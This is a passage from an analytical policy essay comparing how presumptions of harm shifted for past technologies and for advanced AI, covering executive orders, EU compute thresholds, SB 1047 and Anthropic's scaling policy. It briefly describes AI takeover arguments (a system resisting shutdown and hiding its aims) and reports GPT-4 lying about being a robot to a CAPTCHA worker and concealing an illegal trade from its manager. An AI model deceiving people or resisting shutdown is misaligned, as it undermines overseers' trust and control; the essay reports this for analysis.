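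Punctuated equilibrium describes the 1970s well, but Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as one of the cases to develop the theory, so the fit is not independent support. Nuclear power gives Collingridge's argument mixed support. The industry lost much of its political protection despite having billions of dollars already invested, which shows that entrenchment has limits. But the new rules did the most damage to reactors that had not yet been built. The country mostly kept the reactors it had, and the number in operation rose from about 70 to more than 100 in the decade after the accident.

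### Genetically modified crops

Since 1990, European law has required approval before anyone plants or sells a genetically modified crop. The European Union (EU) approved some of these crops up to 1998 and then stopped. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing these products. The halt is known as a de facto moratorium because no law declared it.

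No modified crop had caused an outbreak of illness. But in 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had acknowledged that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. Europeans had good reason to distrust assurances about food, even though the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering.

The EU adopted labeling and tracing rules for genetically modified products in 2003 and resumed approvals in 2004, mostly for import. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU's moratorium on approvals had caused undue delay. European farmers still grew very few genetically modified crops, mainly one insect-resistant maize in Spain. In 2015 the EU allowed member governments to ban cultivation without showing any risk to health or the environment, and more than half of them did.

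Newer techniques can edit a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants produced this way fall under the old restrictions on genetically modified crops. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to exempt an edited plant from most of those restrictions if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Crops with genes from another species still need full approval.

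The EU has thus kept its presumption of harm but changed what triggers it. Under the 2018 ruling, use of the technique was enough, whereas under the 2025 agreement it also matters how much the finished plant differs from a conventional one. This change narrows the presumption more than it reverses it, and it came more than 25 years after the moratorium began, which does not fit Downs's account well. The restrictions may have lasted partly because European shoppers did not notice any cost from them. Collingridge's explanation would be entrenchment, since by 1999 American farmers were planting modified seed on roughly half of their soybean land, while European farmers had little to give up. But American regulators had also been more favorable from the start, which could explain the differences in both planting and policy.

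### Telephones

For much of the twentieth century, American officials presumed that telephone service was a natural monopoly, meaning one network could serve everybody more cheaply than several. The supposed harm was competition, which would duplicate wires and raise costs. AT&T kept its monopoly, and regulators controlled its prices.

The Justice Department settled an antitrust case against AT&T in 1956 on terms that left its monopoly intact. AT&T had to stay within regulated communications and license its patents to others. Jamison (2026) argues in *On AI's 70th Birthday, A Warning About Excessive Regulation* that officials could not see that computing and communications would converge, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. He concedes that nobody can know whether the settlement slowed innovation.

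Microwave radio then let companies carry long-distance calls without laying a wire across the country, which removed part of the reason for presuming a natural monopoly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began admitting competitors at the end of the 1960s. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, and in 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. The break-up took effect in January 1984. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local service to competition, and the FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under it, according to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026).

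The companies then merged again. In 2005 one of the former local companies bought AT&T and took its name. Brookings concludes that "scale won", and that the old AT&T has in key respects reassembled. This renewed concentration does not mean that the old policy presumption returned. The law no longer protects a telephone monopoly against new entrants, and cable and wireless companies also carry calls.

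The presumption about internet providers has changed much faster. Net neutrality rules stop providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, or charging them for priority. The FCC voted to adopt strong rules in 2015, repeal them in 2017 and restore them in 2024, each time 3 to 2 along party lines. A federal appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025 because it thought the statute did not allow them. Neither the votes nor the ruling followed a major failure of the policy they replaced. Hall might answer that the two parties held rival paradigms and neither had won. If so, his theory needs a way to predict when such a contest will end.

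### Is there a common sequence?

| Case | Starting presumption | What changed it | What came back | Hardest for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Dangerous unless contained | Direct tests of the feared harm | Limits on outdoor release and some virus research | Punctuated equilibrium |
| Nuclear power | Beneficial and manageable | A worse public image, reinforced by an accident | Some of the early official support | Collingridge, in part |
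| Modified crops in the EU | Acceptable after case-by-case approval | Distrust of food regulators | Easier access for some edited plants | Downs |
| Telephones | Competition is wasteful | New technology and an antitrust suit | Large companies, without a legal monopoly | Hall, because of net neutrality |

All four cases loosely resemble antitrust, since a presumption changed and something later came back, but the resemblance depends on where the account starts and what counts as coming back. Nuclear power fits if the account starts in 1954, with official enthusiasm. If it starts in 1979, a presumption of harm has recently begun to weaken, but there has been no return yet. For the crops, the account can start with the approvals of the 1990s or with the moratorium, and what came back can be a legal burden, a political mood or a large company. When these choices are left open, almost any policy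 that has changed twice will seem to follow the sequence.

The causes have even less in common. Experiments were the main reason policy changed on gene splicing, higher expected benefits were the main reason on nuclear power, and party control of the FCC determined the rules for internet providers. There is also no sign of a standard interval before rules are relaxed. The NIH began relaxing its rules about two and a half years after issuing them, while the NRC was still working under much of its post-1979 approach four decades later.

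Rules and agencies do tend to outlast the alarm that produced or strengthened them. The NIH guidelines, the NRC, the European approval system and the merger law of 1950 all did. Downs would expect this, as would Baumgartner and Jones. Officials who later want to change a presumption therefore usually have an existing statute, agency or threshold to tighten or loosen.

### What happens in a random sample of risks

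These four cases are famous partly because policy changed so much, so they may not be typical. A well-known claim about Europe and the United States has the same problem. According to an article in The Regulatory Review, American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and European rules have generally been stricter since. The political scientist David Vogel, the claim's main proponent, supported it with detailed case studies, including some on genetically modified foods and chemicals.

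In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tested the claim on a much broader set of risks. They drew 100 at random from a list of 2,878 they had compiled from the research literature, and compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. A risk scored +1 in a year when Europe had the stricter rules, −1 when the United States did, and 0 when the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell.

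Averaged over all the risks and years, Europe and the United States did not differ significantly in strictness. They were equally strict throughout in 33 cases, although for 12 of these the researchers had found no information about regulation. Europe was stricter for the whole period in 11 cases and the United States in 9. The balance shifted toward greater strictness in Europe in 21 cases and in the United States in 14. In the remaining 12, it went back and forth or changed in some other complicated way.

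Between the first five years and the last five, the average score moved 0.12 points toward Europe, or 0.06 points when the researchers gave less weight to scores they were unsure of. A shift of 0.06 points is equivalent to 3 risks in 100 switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. It is also smaller than the average gap of 0.10 points between the two scorers, though both found a slight movement toward Europe after about 1990.

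Only five of the 100 risks showed the full switch that Vogel described. Vogel replied that he was writing about important risks caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, answered that businesses caused at least 80 of the sampled risks, and the five switches made up only 6 percent of those. They added that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, which kill very many people, had stricter rules in the United States after 1990. Their reply is convincing about regulation in general but less so about the most prominent disputes, because Vogel also counted political salience as a form of importance, and deaths do not measure that.

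The study is a weaker test of whether presumptions move in cycles. It compares two governments with each other, so if both tightened a rule and later relaxed it together, the score would stay at zero. It also records which side was stricter but not by how much, so it tends to miss partial reversion. Europe could adopt a severe restriction and then drop half of it without changing the score, as long as its rule remained the stricter one. Hammitt and colleagues scored the rules as written, without checking enforcement, which would have hidden much of what happened to American merger policy.

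The study does show how badly famous cases can mislead. Suppose that 10 of every 100 presumptions eventually reverse, and that historians cover 80 percent of those but only 10 percent of the others. Readers would know of 8 reversals and 9 presumptions that lasted, so reversal would seem to happen about half the time, when the true rate is one in ten. These numbers are invented, but a preference for dramatic cases would always make reversal seem more common than it is.

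A fair estimate would require a list of presumptions compiled as governments adopted them, before anyone knew how they would turn out. The list would have to include cases like American drug law, which few people would think of as an example of how presumptions change. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works before selling it. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration have created faster routes to approval for some drugs, but companies still bear the burden of proof more than sixty years later.

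## How did governments come to presume that advanced AI is dangerous?

Governments began to treat advanced AI as dangerous in 2023, although it had not caused a disaster like thalidomide. They relied mainly on arguments and forecasts, many of which came from a small research community that had worried about the subject for years.

### The argument before 2023

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, so people would need a way to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, said such risks were one reason they started the companies.

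*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) breaks the basic case that advanced AI is dangerous into three claims: people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, they can do it fairly soon, and the machine may pursue other goals at people's expense unless developers match its goals to human values.

He supports the first claim by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. The last claim depends on two ideas about goals. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable machine need not care about people. And a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. It might also hide its aims until it was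 strong enough to act on them, in which case good behavior in tests would prove little.

This explains how a catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is. Häggström concedes that nobody has proved the claim about goals. The claim about timing changed most in the early 2020s. By his account, the most respected forecast of 2020 put the decisive breakthrough about three decades away, while by 2024 many people at the leading companies expected it within ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, which gave politicians a reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously.

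### The letters and the Senate hearing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023). The signatories wanted developers to build more powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. This position was a full presumption of harm, with the burden of persuasion on the developer. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause. The leading laboratories kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

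In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that regulation was essential. He proposed an agency that would license models above some level of capability and could revoke those licenses. A developer would have to satisfy the agency before going ahead, much as a drug company does. Christina Montgomery of IBM testified at the same hearing that Congress should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Her approach would have kept the default in favor of development. Congress did not create a licensing agency.

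Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the research behind modern AI. The statement gave no probability of extinction and assigned no duties, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it. It affected what officials were willing to say in public more than it affected who bore the burden of proof.

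### Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

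Nobody can tell whether a model fits this definition without testing it, so the order used a training-compute threshold in the meantime. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the federal government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
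- who held the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that minimum would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ / 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of capacity, it would take 29 days.

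The government thus assumed that models above the threshold might be dangerous enough that it needed to know about them. A company had to provide information, but it did not have to get permission to train or release such a model, or persuade anyone that the model was safe.

The order also set an explicit presumption for a proposed rule that would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, a model "shall be considered" potentially useful for malicious cyber activity if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and was trained on a cluster above the size threshold. The order had no procedure for showing that a particular model was harmless, so the presumption was conclusive while the interim criteria lasted, though it only led to a report.

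Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore mostly targeted models that did not yet exist. The entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct because President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Bletchley, the safety institutes and Seoul

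On November 1 and 2, 2023, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. The signatories promised to cooperate and meet again, but they set no thresholds or penalties and placed no new burden of proof on developers. The declaration was therefore closer to an official consensus than a policy presumption.

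Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. The institutes could test models and publish testing methods, but they had no legal power to stop a release or demand access, so their work depended on the companies' consent. The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk from its models that it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. In the extreme case, a company that could not do so would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments placed the burden of proof on the developer on paper, but they were voluntary, and each company chose its own threshold and judged its own evidence.

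### The European Union's compute presumption

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly according to its use, so a system for screening job applicants faced stricter rules than a spam filter. After ChatGPT, legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties for these models began to apply a year later.

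The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The provider does not need permission to sell it.

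The basic fact is a number, as in merger law, and developers can estimate it with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 series, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Training it therefore took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one.

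Providers can rebut the presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers can often do this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must persuade the Commission, which must reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider cannot demonstrate its point.

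In guidelines it prepared in 2025, the Commission described two ways a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The provider can present evidence, such as scores on standard tests, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Or it can accept that the model is that capable and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers them a way to manage a risk that still exists. The provider must carry out its duties while the Commission considers the arguments.

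The Commission can designate a model below the training threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

The Commission can also change the threshold without a new statute. The Act requires it to do so by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. A fixed threshold can become outdated because better training methods may let developers build a dangerous model with less computation. Also, as the best models improve, more of the models above 10²⁵ will no longer be among the most advanced. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission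 calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The great advantage of using compute is that a developer knows the number before the model exists.

Only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when the Act passed. By April 2026, tens of models were about to exceed it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had already pushed for a higher number. The consolidated Act of July 2026 still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

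### What evidence did governments have?

Expert judgment was the most widely cited evidence. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

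These figures show that the worry extended beyond a fringe, but they are poor estimates of the risk. Only about 15 percent of the researchers contacted replied, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. Answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that machines could do every occupation only by 2116.

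A forecasting tournament in 2022 brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

By the decision rule for presumptions, a 3 percent risk justifies restriction if the harm is more than about 32 times as bad as the lost benefits. At 0.38 percent the harm must be about 262 times as bad. Many people would say that extinction easily passes both tests. But the rule assumes that restriction prevents the harm. If a measure costs *c* and removes only a fraction *r* of the risk, it is worthwhile when

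*r* × *pH* > *c*

Nobody knew the value of *r* for a six-month pause, and *c* might have been large. It is far smaller for a reporting duty, which gets information from the companies that have it. The evidence available in 2023 seems good enough to justify reporting and testing, but it was much too weak to justify a general halt unless one already gave extinction overwhelming weight.

Direct tests of models gave little sign of immediate catastrophe. While testing GPT-4 before its release, researchers had it ask a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have impaired vision. In a separate stock-trading simulation, GPT-4 traded on an illegal tip and hid the reason from its manager. Häggström cites both as early signs of deception, but calls them isolated and relatively harmless. The researchers who ran the CAPTCHA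 test also found that GPT-4 could not yet copy itself and survive on its own.

In January 2024, RAND, a research organization, and OpenAI each published an experiment on biological weapons. Neither found that access to a language model made a statistically significant difference to people planning an attack or answering questions about one. In May, Britain's safety institute reported that several leading models could solve simple hacking exercises but struggled with university-level ones, and that users could easily get around the models' safeguards.

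These results cover the models of 2023 and 2024 and provide little evidence about later ones. Even at the time, they could not settle the argument, because the people who wanted a presumption of danger were mostly worried about models that nobody had built.

Governments had hardly any real incidents to learn from. In mid-2023 news outlets reported that a simulated military drone had killed its operator to complete its mission. The American colonel who had told the story then explained that it was only a thought experiment.

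### Present harms and catastrophic ones

There was much better evidence of ordinary harm. The Dutch tax authority, for example, had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits, and had used an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Many researchers who studied such cases objected to the pause letter because it drew attention to speculative dangers while companies were already hurting people.

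Bristow and colleagues warn against sorting everyone into two camps, but they identify two real disagreements. The first is over probability. Researchers worried about catastrophe think developers will eventually be able to build systems that nobody can control, while their critics think the chance of this is negligible or zero in the foreseeable future. The second is over whose interests come first. The worried researchers tend to count the number of people affected, including future generations, while their critics give priority to disadvantaged people who bear most of the harm now. In the decision rule, they disagree about both *p* and *H*, so better tests of models could settle only part of the dispute.

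The critics also claimed that attention to extinction displaced other concerns. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that this focus often overshadowed material harms in policy debates and drew effort away from enforcing existing laws. Vice President Kamala Harris made a milder version of this argument in London during the Bletchley summit. She called the existential threats profound, but said that harms already occurring also "feel existential" to many of the people affected.

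Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, replies that attention need not be a fixed quantity. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that work on present harms gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people became more supportive of addressing present harms after reading about catastrophic risk. Both findings are preliminary. ChatGPT made every AI topic more popular in 2023, and people can tell a researcher they support something without having to act on it. Still, the findings count against the confident claim that concern about catastrophic risk deprived work on present harms of attention and resources. Order 14110 also dealt with discrimination, fraud and privacy, and the AI Act kept its rules on hiring and other risky uses.

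Bristow and colleagues note that both groups blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability, and that they supported many of the same policies. A requirement to test models and disclose the results could serve either group's purpose.

### Did companies gain from the alarm?

Some critics suspected that companies encouraged fear of AI, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Licensing could also protect established companies from competitors that cannot afford to comply, as Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, objected in 2023. Rules that apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations largely avoid this problem, since only companies able to spend very large sums on training would reach that threshold.

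The AI Now Institute makes a somewhat different complaint, arguing that concern about safety brought governments closer to the industry because most of the resulting measures were voluntary and companies helped set the standards. It also points out that within fifteen months of Altman's testimony, OpenAI was lobbying against a minor safety provision in California. The California bill would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, but the governor vetoed it. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this.

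This opposition counts against the theory that large companies wanted strict rules to burden their rivals. It fits better with the institute's view that the companies welcomed regulation as long as it was voluntary or they could shape it. But company interests cannot explain where the fear came from, because researchers had made the main arguments before OpenAI existed. They also don't explain why Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

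## What turned AI policy against that presumption between 2024 and early 2026?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI had lobbied against. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it also covered modified versions on which another developer had spent at least $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

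This was much less than the licensing Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate. No agency had to approve a model in advance, and the state would have had to prove any violation in court. But the bill set a safety standard and required developers to produce evidence about whether they met it.

### A veto that accepted the danger

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one, so a law aimed only at large models might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

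Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He enlisted leading researchers to help the state develop an alternative to the bill he vetoed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the governor's stated reasons for the veto were the real ones. Newsom had objected that the bill missed small models, but Mowshowitz thought he would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same compute threshold as SB 1047, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion.

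### The federal reversal

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report large training runs and safety tests. Three days later he replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Officials had to review everything agencies had done under the old order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI. The new order contained no finding about how dangerous AI was.

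On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, the successor to those at Bletchley and Seoul. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that restrictions would unfairly benefit established companies. He also said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window". The speech had no legal effect, but the United States also broke with more than 60 nations by not signing the summit's statement, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Britain declined to sign too, complaining that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*.

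Three days after the speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it would continue to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said that its work "won't change". *Computing* took the renaming as further evidence that Britain would follow the United States toward lighter regulation, but the announcement supports a narrower reading.

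In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the department kept the center's voluntary testing agreements and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

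The word "demonstrable" puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a danger. Newsom had also used it when he praised the institute's earlier work. Still, the government kept testing whether advanced AI could help with chemical weapons, which suggests it did not think the technology was harmless.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended removing regulations, building data centers faster and considering a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give that state funding. It also recommended researching how to control AI systems, testing the most capable models for national security risks, and screening customers who order synthetic DNA. The plan did not bind companies, and agencies still had to carry out most of its recommendations.

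The last federal step of 2025 targeted state AI laws. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a bill that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws, except those on child protection and a few other subjects.

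A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Farmer explains in *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* that this order directs federal agencies and will probably lead to lawsuits over individual state laws. Until a court or Congress acted, companies still had to obey those laws.

### Retreats without a change of government

The European Commission also became less willing to impose burdens, although it had the same president throughout this period. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability because it saw no prospect that the member governments and Parliament would agree on it. The directive would have let courts in some cases presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did, leaving the company to disprove it.

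In July 2025 a European Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in applying the AI Act, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk uses of AI. Duties for uses such as hiring would start as late as December 2027 instead of August 2026, and duties for AI in products such as medical devices as late as August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not change the Act's presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A version of the proposal became law in July 2026.

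Anthropic's retreat was the most surprising, because the company had imposed the burden of showing adequate safeguards on itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, tied each level of capability to safeguards the company had to have in place. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This was a presumption of harm, because Anthropic had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate.

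Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on February 24, 2026, without that pledge (Anthropic, 2026). The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version replaces the old trigger with published safety plans and risk reports, and provides for outside review of some reports.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. The earlier rule for costly measures, *r* × *pH* > *c*, illustrates this. Suppose the expected harm *pH* is 100 and a pause costs each developer 10. If one developer pauses alone and the others take its customers, the pause might remove only 5 percent of the risk, a benefit of 5. If four developers pause together and remove 80 percent, the benefit is 80 and the total cost is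 40. Each developer would therefore be right to support a rule binding all four while refusing to pause alone.

This argument holds even if *p* has not fallen, though with a low enough *p* even the joint pause would fail the test. It is a reason to ask governments for a common rule, but it is also awkward for Anthropic, since a promise to pause only when it would lose little by pausing is worth less to everyone else. An insider's personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the old pledge was weaker than many people believed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitment.

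### Had the predicted harms failed to appear?

Critics of the presumption could point out that in the three years after the pause letter, laboratories trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no catastrophe followed. People who want to restrict a technology should have to explain why their warnings have not come true, especially if they keep saying the danger will come with the next model.

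How much the absence of a catastrophe should change anyone's mind depends on what the warnings predicted. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 30 percent chance that advanced AI was extremely dangerous. If that hypothesis implied a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe by early 2026, the absence of one lowers the estimate to about 15 percent. If it implied only a 5 percent chance, the estimate falls to about 29 percent. Most of the prominent warnings concerned later systems, so they resemble the 5 percent case. People who expected disaster from models slightly better than GPT-4 were wrong, but the record so far is weak evidence about much more capable models.

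State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also denied that the harms were hypothetical. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

Evidence for his view grew in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In November, the company reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign against about thirty organizations. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked technical detail, and a company's account of its own product is not independent evidence. But the available test results looked more worrying in late 2025 than in early 2024, while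 policy moved in the other direction.

### Is computation a poor measure of danger?

Newsom's objection to compute thresholds became stronger four months after his veto, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best released model on many tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek built it on a model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the main training run took

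6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of SB 1047's. Developers were also learning to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which these thresholds hardly capture.

Defenders of thresholds usually reply that a threshold only identifies which models deserve a closer look. Merger law has relied for decades on market shares, which predict harm imperfectly. A poor proxy does less damage when it triggers only a light duty, because developers of wrongly flagged models then face little extra work. A threshold can still miss a dangerous small model, but repealing it would not catch that model either. DeepSeek's success therefore supported adding a capability test, as the European rules partly do, but gave little reason to have no trigger at all.

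### Would restriction hand the lead to China?

DeepSeek's release also strengthened the argument from competition. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, which praises the Paris speech, called it a wake-up call. On this view, if America restricted AI, Chinese developers would continue, so the danger would remain and an authoritarian government would gain influence over the technology and over what people may say with it. In the decision rule, foreign competition lowers *r* and raises *c*, which is a serious objection to a unilateral halt even for someone who thinks *p* is high.

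The argument about competition with China is much less persuasive against reporting and testing requirements. DeepSeek caught up while American developers faced no federal limit on training, so regulation can hardly explain why their lead had shrunk. China had itself required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023. The American government did not put the lead above all other goals either. Three days before signing Order 14365, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved customers in China its H200 chips, which are among the most useful for training AI.

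In *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt part of the race argument. They note that a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, as with nuclear power, and so has its own reason to regulate. They limit this point to accidents and set aside military uses and cyberattacks on other countries, where the incentive to race is stronger.

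### Will AI spread slowly enough?

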